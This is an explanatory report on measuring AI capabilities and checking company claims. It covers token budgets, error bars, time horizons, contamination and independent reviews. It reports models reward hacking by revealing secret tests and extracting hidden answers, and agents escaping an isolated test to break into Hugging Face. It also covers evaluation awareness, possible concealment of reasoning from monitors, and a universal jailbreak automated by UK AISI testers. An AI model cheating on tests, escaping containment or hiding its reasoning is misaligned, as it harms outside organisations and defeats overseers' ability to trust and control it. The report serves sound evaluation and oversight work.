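The right set-up for a test depends on the question being asked. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important details of a long job as the record grows. A tester who wants to know the most the model can do should therefore use compaction. But a tester who uses it for GPT-5.5 and not for a rival is no longer comparing the two models alone. Using the same harness for both may also favor one model. OpenAI thinks it would be best in principle to build a harness for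 every system and task, but concedes that this is currently impractical. Rankings by crowd vote avoid the problem only because they measure something else, namely which answers people prefer.

A refusal counts as a result in a safeguard test but mostly as missing data in a capability test. Safeguard tests also need an attacker with realistic tools. UK AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build a harness that inserted the pattern and kept it in place as the conversation continued. If they had only typed prompts by hand, they could have missed how well the attack worked when automated. But the playbook warns that giving the attacker far too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or more severe than it is.

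OpenAI's scheme doesn't cover how outsiders should measure propensities, such as a tendency to deceive, because a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change how it misbehaves.

### The effect of the budget

UK AISI found that raising the token budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, according to OpenAI's playbook. Performance was still rising at the largest budget tested, so the result is a lower bound on what the models could do.

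Extra tokens can help by giving an agent time to explore and correct mistakes in one long attempt, or by letting the tester run several shorter attempts and see whether any succeeds. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested models over a range of budgets and found that about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks were solved only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more. On public tests of software engineering, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. But on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

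When every task has the same tight token limit, the longest tasks are cut off while short ones still get a full attempt. In UK AISI's software and cyber tests, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2 each time the human time doubled. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for its cyber range "The Last Ones", and no model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

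The number of tokens a model can use during a test can greatly change its result. UK AISI estimated that the best recent models complete cyber tasks 80% of the time at a task length of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on the token budget testers choose.

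The right budget varies from test to test. If the concern is a well-funded criminal group, the useful figure may be the cost per success. If an attempt costs $50 and works 2% of the time, an attacker who can tell when it has worked would pay about $2,500 per success, which may be a low price for the result. A table that gave only the 2% success rate would omit this cost and make the model look harmless.

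UK AISI now tests at several token budgets. It is trying to define the smallest informative budget by finding the point where more tokens no longer allow systems to complete harder tasks. It is also working on ways to forecast the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones.

### Error bars and the 3/n rule

Even with a perfect set-up, a score would vary by chance. Suppose an agent solves 120 of 200 independent tasks, a success rate p of 0.6. The standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary from one sample of tasks to another, is

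√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval reaches roughly two standard errors either way, so the tester should report 60%, give or take 7 points. Halving that margin would take four times as many tasks.

The formula gives the wrong margin when the results are not independent. Suppose the 200 results came from 25 tasks that the agent tried eight times each. If it always solves some tasks and always fails the others, the repeats add no information, and the margin is 19 points rather than 7. Real agents fall between this case and full independence. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks written to a common template cause the same problem, since an agent that solves one will probably solve the others.

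Small samples can also make two models look more different than they are. The later Mythos Preview checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time over ten attempts each. Testers who can run only ten attempts should publish the counts, as UK AISI did, because "60% against 30%" makes the difference seem much more certain.

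The standard error formula is misleading when a test finds no failures. If a safeguard stops all of 300 attacks, the observed failure rate is zero and so is the standard error, which wrongly suggests that the safeguard is certain to be perfect. A better method is to find the highest true failure rate that would still produce no failures at least 5% of the time. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound after 300 trials without a failure is about 1%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 10,000 failures.

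For very small samples, 3/n is slightly too cautious. After ten clean trials it gives 30%, when the exact figure is 26%. It can also be far too reassuring. If the 300 attacks are variations on one idea that happened not to work, the tester has run something closer to a single trial. Real attackers also don't pick prompts at random. They reuse any prompt that works, so a system with a tiny failure rate in a random sample may offer little protection against them.

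Neither formula covers mistakes in the test itself, so an interval of 7 points doesn't account for a weak harness, a leaked answer key or a model that cheats.

### The mathematics of time horizons

METR turns its pass-or-fail results into a time horizon by fitting a curve. For a task that takes a human t minutes,

P(success on a task of length t) = 1/(1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the two logarithms cancel and the probability is one half. Each doubling of the task's length then lowers the odds of success by the same factor.

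For an invented model with h = 120 minutes and b = 0.6, an eight-hour task (480 minutes) is two doublings beyond the horizon, so the probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. On a 30-minute task it is about 77%. The model reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less. A model with a two-hour horizon would therefore be a poor choice for someone who needs two-hour jobs done reliably.

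A time horizon measures how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The people timed are more like new hires than experienced staff, because they start each task without knowing the project. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as one-hour work, so short jobs can't be added up to reach a long horizon.

To fit the curve, METR finds the values of h and b that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. It then estimates the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the task families, tasks and attempts, fits the curve again, and records how much h changes. This accounts for some of the dependence between results that the simple formula ignores.

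The fitted curve can still give odd results. METR (2026) examined its own results in March, when Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. The model occasionally failed very easy tasks. Such failures are almost impossible under a steep curve, so the best fit was a shallower one. As an experiment, METR changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This strictly improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. METR (2026) had already warned in January that improvement on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because a curve with only two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately.

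METR's review in March also estimated how much other choices and errors affect the 50% horizon.

| Source of uncertainty | Estimated effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the collection | Often a factor of two either way |
| Shape of the curve | Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' horizons by up to 35% |
| Errors in the human times | Correcting them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 60% |

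METR's figures for how long tasks take people are rough. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated many of the longest recorded times, and the tasks with those times have the most influence on the best models' scores. METR has also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, an unnecessary term that had raised some recent time horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20%.

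Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's public data, replacing the assumption that success falls steadily as tasks get longer with a flexible curve, which better predicted results on unseen tasks. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

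*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some experts fail is probably longer than the successful times suggest. METR's own correction for noisy times lowers the horizons instead. The rate of growth is therefore more certain than any single model's horizon, although the doubling time could also be wrong if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

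### The newest time horizons

METR's tasks have been getting too easy to measure the most capable models. In January, METR (2026) expanded the collection by a third, to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. By May, it was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to what the model could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic.

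The evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied even less on a broad set of tasks. METR (2026) concluded that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at work that a computer can check. Its main evidence was a strong result on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, along with a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. The conclusion may well be right, but nobody can calculate a standard error for it from this evidence.

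*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

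The models did much worse when success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This may be because developers can train a model by reward far more easily when a computer can check the answer.

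Tests on ordinary work support the same conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation where she works. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that time horizons estimated from that index, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. His figures are extrapolations from Epoch's index, so they aren't direct evidence of an error in METR's measurements, but they are a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can replace an employee for a week.

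METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks. METR also declines to publish a 99% horizon, though many users would want that level of reliability, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.

### Reward hacking

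Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that the tester did not intend. An agent might find the hidden answers or write a program that satisfies the automatic checker without doing the job. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then identified runs in which the model had hacked the task, and when METR stopped counting those as successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

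Cheating made the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon almost useless. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Excluding the runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because the model had cheated on several of the long tasks that METR most needed. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

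None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats may have been able to solve the task honestly, so marking the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding the exploit took skill. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

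Reviewers find hacks by searching transcripts, reading suspicious runs and checking how the agent reached its answer. They are most likely to miss a shortcut that looks like normal work, especially in a run that nobody flagged. A low rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that the model rarely cheats or that reviewers often miss it.

### Contamination, refusals and broken tasks

Contamination occurs when a model was trained on the test questions or close copies of them, or can find the answers online during the test. Its score then includes credit for recalled or looked-up answers. Evaluators guard against this by writing new tasks and keeping them private. They can also ask the model for details of a task that it could give only if it had been trained on the task.

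Evaluators can also check whether a model was trained on test tasks by comparing its scores on public and private tasks. METR found that removing public tasks usually changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5–10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the difference came from the public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked genuine because the model was unusually good at that type of problem. A gap between public and private scores is therefore a reason to suspect training on the public tasks, but not enough to establish whether it happened. The comparison would also miss private tasks that resemble something in the training data, and a model may have learned from a close copy of a task even if it can't recite that copy.

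Refusals make a capable model look weak. Explicit refusals are easy to find, but a vague or deliberately incomplete answer looks much like a poor attempt. Evaluators should report how many refusals they found and whether they counted them as failures. They can also repeat the test with a helpful-only version of the model, if the developer provides one.

Some tasks are faulty. The answer key may be wrong, a file may be missing, or the scoring program may require a detail that the instructions omit. These faults usually lower scores, but others raise them, as when the agent can look up the correct fix in a code archive. OpenAI considers broken tasks common enough to treat as a standard risk.

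Having people try the tasks first catches many of these problems, and so does reading the runs when every agent fails a task. But if no human can finish the task either, the testers have to work out whether it is broken or just very hard. Testers are less likely to investigate a faulty task that models pass. Broken tasks matter more as models improve. If 5% of the tasks on a test are impossible, the best honest score is 95%, and small differences between scores just below that may be mostly luck.

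### Deliberate underperformance and evaluation awareness

A model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, to avoid the consequences of a high score. OpenAI's playbook recounts that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this in a situation where the model understood that a high score might lead the developer to block its release or remove the skill through further training. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task, so its behaviour gave little sign of sandbagging.

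Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of samples from the sandbagging test and 0% of the comparison samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of its alignment. The 52% measures evaluation awareness, not cheating. It makes the good result less reassuring, because nobody observed how the model would have behaved in the same situation without suspecting a test.

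Reading a model's reasoning is one of the few ways to look for either problem directly. METR (2025) used it to check whether GPT-5 was deliberately underperforming, and also found some cheating. But this works only if the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it. If a developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model might learn to leave it out. For this reason, METR was glad that OpenAI had not done this with GPT-5.6 Sol.

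METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI's monitoring had caught cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably also have noticed something worse, such as a systematic pursuit of power. A future model that was caught misbehaving much less often might worry METR more, because it could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators could check this only with deep access to the developer's internal systems.

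## Comparing independent results with company claims

A company and an outside tester can publish different figures for the same AI system even if neither made a mistake. They may have tested different versions, asked different questions or given the system different amounts of time. A difference between their figures counts against the company's claim only if both measured the same thing, or if the outside tester measured something closer to what users need to know.

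### Matching the claim to the test

Readers can check five points before they compare the numbers.

| Match | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Version | Did both sides test the same checkpoint, with the same instructions and safeguards? |
| Population | Did the patients, users or questions come from similar groups? |
| Task | Did both count the same outcome as a success, at the same point in time? |
| Budget | Did the system have the same time, tokens and tools? |
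| Metric | Did both calculate the same quantity from the results? |

Differences in metrics are easy to overlook. OpenAI has scored one of its hacking tests by whether a model solves a task in at least one of 12 attempts, while UK AISI reports average success on single attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). An agent that solves each task on 20% of its attempts would score 20% under UK AISI's method. Under OpenAI's method, it would fail a task only if all 12 attempts failed, so its expected score would be 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%.

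Once readers know how the tests differ, they can ask whether chance could explain the gap. If the company's score has a standard error of s₁, the outsider's has s₂, and the two used separate samples, the standard error of the gap is

√(s₁² + s₂²)

A gap more than about twice this size is unlikely to be due to chance. If both sides used the same questions, they can compare the results question by question, which usually gives a more precise answer. Finding the cause of a real gap requires rerunning the test and changing one thing at a time, which outsiders can't do if the company has withdrawn the version it first tested. Matching results need the same care, because both testers may have used the same faulty answer key.

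Some company claims, such as that a risk is low or that the company has found three incidents, contain no score. To assess them, outsiders have to judge whether they saw enough of the evidence and whether it supports the company's conclusion.

### What counts as predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors need to treat it early. Epic, a US medical records software company, built a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals and health systems were using the Epic Sepsis Model by June 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation in JAMA Internal Medicine. They ran the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

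Both sides reported the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of sepsis cases a model catches against the share of patients without sepsis it wrongly flags, at every possible alarm threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

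Epic's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, but the Michigan researchers measured 0.63, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The study included so many patients that its 95% confidence interval was only 0.62 to 0.64, so chance can't explain the gap.

The researchers also measured sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases that set off the alarm, because a hospital can't work out from an AUC how many cases an alarm will catch. At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, sensitivity was 33%, yet the model raised an alarm in 18% of all hospital stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

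Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital would before using it. Choosing another threshold would have changed the model's sensitivity but not its AUC.

Most of the disagreement was about what counted as predicting sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when it began. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and left out scores the model gave after a clinician had intervened. One of the researchers said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients (quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Both figures could therefore be correct. The Michigan figure is more useful to a hospital, because a warning adds little when doctors are already treating the patient for sepsis.

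A later Michigan study, published in NEJM AI in 2024, measured how much the timing of the model's scores matters. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when they counted only those from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the information the model relied on seems to have reflected what doctors already suspected.

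A study of nine hospitals found that Epic's sepsis model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people (Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). The medical news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was overhauling the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and was advising hospitals to train it on their own data. The 2021 figures therefore describe an old version, and a hospital buying the newer one needs to test it on its own patients.

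### A bigger budget for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it could solve more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. The released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Crouse (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's o3* that "the latest results show o3 did worse than OpenAI originally stated," which was the usual interpretation in the trade press.

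Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 15-point gap between the two scores. Epoch tested 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180. If so, the standard errors of the scores are about 1.8 and 3.2 points, and the gap is about four times its own standard error of 3.7 points.

The tests also differed in computing power and model version. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model had far more computing power than usual. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI's own published results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's 10%. The released o3 was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI had tuned it for everyday use. Nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the December model,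 so it remains unknown how much of the gap each difference caused.

Epoch's test therefore supported OpenAI's lower figure but did not confirm the higher one. A customer who bought o3 expecting it to solve a quarter of the problems would still have been disappointed. OpenAI could have avoided most of the confusion by presenting both scores equally prominently and stating how much compute each one used.

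OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, commissioning 300 problems from Epoch. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged this after contributors complained that they had not known. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train on them. Epoch kept back a separate set of problems for independent testing. The funding didn't stop Epoch from publishing a result that embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI's access to the answers made the company's own score harder to trust.

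According to Our World in Data, the benchmark now has 350 problems, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to some of them. Models have since exceeded both disputed scores. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the best result at 94% by September 2026.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. It claimed that the model was "a leap" in finding and exploiting software flaws. Some sceptics thought this was marketing and pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests.

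In June, Epoch AI combined public results from about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The interval for Mythos Preview excludes zero, so the evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at exploiting flaws, although the size of the jump is uncertain.

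The sceptics had reasonable grounds for their view. Mythos Preview had two versions, and some of the published scores came from an early checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5. The organisations in Anthropic's programme received a much stronger version. Several of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated: the best models already scored close to the maximum, so the benchmarks could show little difference between them. The difference became clear after UK AISI and others tested the stronger version and new, harder benchmarks appeared.

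Epoch was less sure about Anthropic's claim on finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This is weaker evidence for the claim than it seems, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

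Curl, a widely used piece of software, was a harder test because people had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found problems better than the earlier tools had. Other users were more impressed, and Mozilla compared the model to elite security researchers. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws came mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

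Quinn reported that UK AISI found a "step up" from earlier models but could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. A high score on an exercise with weak defences doesn't show whether it could. By the time Epoch published its review, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5, which it described as only modestly better than Mythos Preview at hacking.

### Chatbots' answers about voting

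Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. NPR reported the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). In October, 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 or 8%, so the overall rate is a poor measure of any one chatbot's accuracy.

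Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. Software companies use this interface to build their own products, and it can behave differently from the website or app that a voter would open. The objection was fair, since the testers wanted to know what voters would be told. Testers can check it by putting the same questions to the public product. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface, so Anthropic's explanation has little support unless the company can show that the two tests differed in some other way.

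Microsoft didn't dispute the figures in the same way, and said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Only a new test with the same questions could confirm the improvement. The testers would also need to update the answer key, because registration deadlines and polling places change.

### Whether Anthropic's research had doubled in speed

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains why the company considered the risk of catastrophe from its models low. Its argument about misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm from a misaligned model. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*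 (2026). The company also rated the risk from automated research, in which AI takes over or greatly speeds up researchers' work, as "low".

METR reviewed the two subjects separately and with very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could examine the report's reasoning but not check its facts against other records. After Anthropic commented on a draft, they made small changes to their wording and method but not to their conclusions.

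For METR's review of automated research, published in November, Anthropic also supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with its researchers. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the speed of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In its public report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain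 in the private version.

| Estimated speed-up | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public estimate in August |
| Just under 2, though more than 2 "seems plausible" | Anthropic's private estimate in August |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one of the indicators in Anthropic's private report |
| 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | The recent rise in Anthropic's combined benchmark score, compared with its earlier rise |
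| 1.1 to 2.9 | The same rise under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are |
| About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise | The judgement of most of the METR team about well-specified tasks in October |
| About 12 | Anthropic staff's view of how much faster they do their own work, from informal polls |

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so METR's work doesn't show that Anthropic's central estimate was wrong. But the public wording made Anthropic sound more confident than it was that it remained below the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

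The 12-fold figure measures something different. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may find nothing useful. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It was more willing to estimate the cause of the faster progress, and attributed about 80% of the increase by October to AI, though it called this a subjective judgement.

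News reports simplified the result further. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But METR's judgement covered only well-specified tasks, and its baseline was March 2024 to October 2025.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. The same week, Anthropic stated in a filing for prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks the company already has. Readers can't judge this for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could help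 other companies go faster.

An earlier review shows why it helps to judge a conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In February, Anthropic reported a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would automate research. METR (2026) examined the report in May and found that the staff survey Anthropic relied on had too small a sample and poorly framed questions, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the public report, and METR published a second review that accounted for the expected changes.

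### How many agents attacked Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that two of its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate how the agents had behaved. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at its offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

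The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents sent one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI counted the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, while the investigators counted agents, which are separate running copies of a model. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the 700 with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible, but OpenAI's figure referred to models. Wijk and colleagues attributed about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Their evidence supports OpenAI's count of two models, though they couldn't rule out a small contribution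 from others. It also shows the scale of the attack, which the model count did not.

The investigators gave a more specific account of the motive than OpenAI's first announcement did. The agents seemed to want to learn how the scoring program worked more than to steal the answers. Many already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly believed that the program would also check how they had got it. OpenAI reached a similar view in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and confirmed that its version of the test made no such check, so the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

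The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, yet OpenAI said its models had failed to produce a correct answer on only 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. The figures probably differ because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct answer however the agent had obtained it, so an agent could pass a task that had no legitimate solution. The unsolved tasks were central to the incident and made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

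The outside findings also have limits. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they described the gaps in this set in a draft, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. To check the coverage, they traced 100 random messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. The model made several errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

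OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which was not running on the evaluation, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim therefore rests on the company's own retrospective tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training by reward and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

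Freedman and Hadfield argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that the public knew of such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is not quite true of this attack, because Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with its own agents. The argument fits Anthropic better, because its models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests and nobody noticed for months.

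Anthropic found those three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic found the error itself, as a result of preparing for an outside review. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

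## Who pays evaluators, who may publish, and who checks them

Many of the outside findings about Anthropic and OpenAI came from people the companies had invited. Even a skilled, honest evaluator can give the public a skewed picture if the company paid her, chose her, offered her a job, narrowed her questions or cut her report. Removing one of these influences often leaves the others in place.

| Influence | How it can bias a result | Main safeguards |
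|---|---|---|
| Money | An evaluator who needs the next contract avoids harsh conclusions | Disclosure of payments; pooled funding |
| Selection | The company picks whoever it expects to be lenient | Standard contracts; selection by somebody else |
| Staff ties | Evaluators go easy on friends, former colleagues or a possible employer | Disclosure; cooling-off periods |
| Control over scope | Nobody examines the most awkward subject | Contracts that let evaluators choose their questions and report refusals |
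| Control over publication | Readers see the favourable findings only, or conclusions without evidence | No veto; narrow grounds for redaction; a right to disclose redactions |

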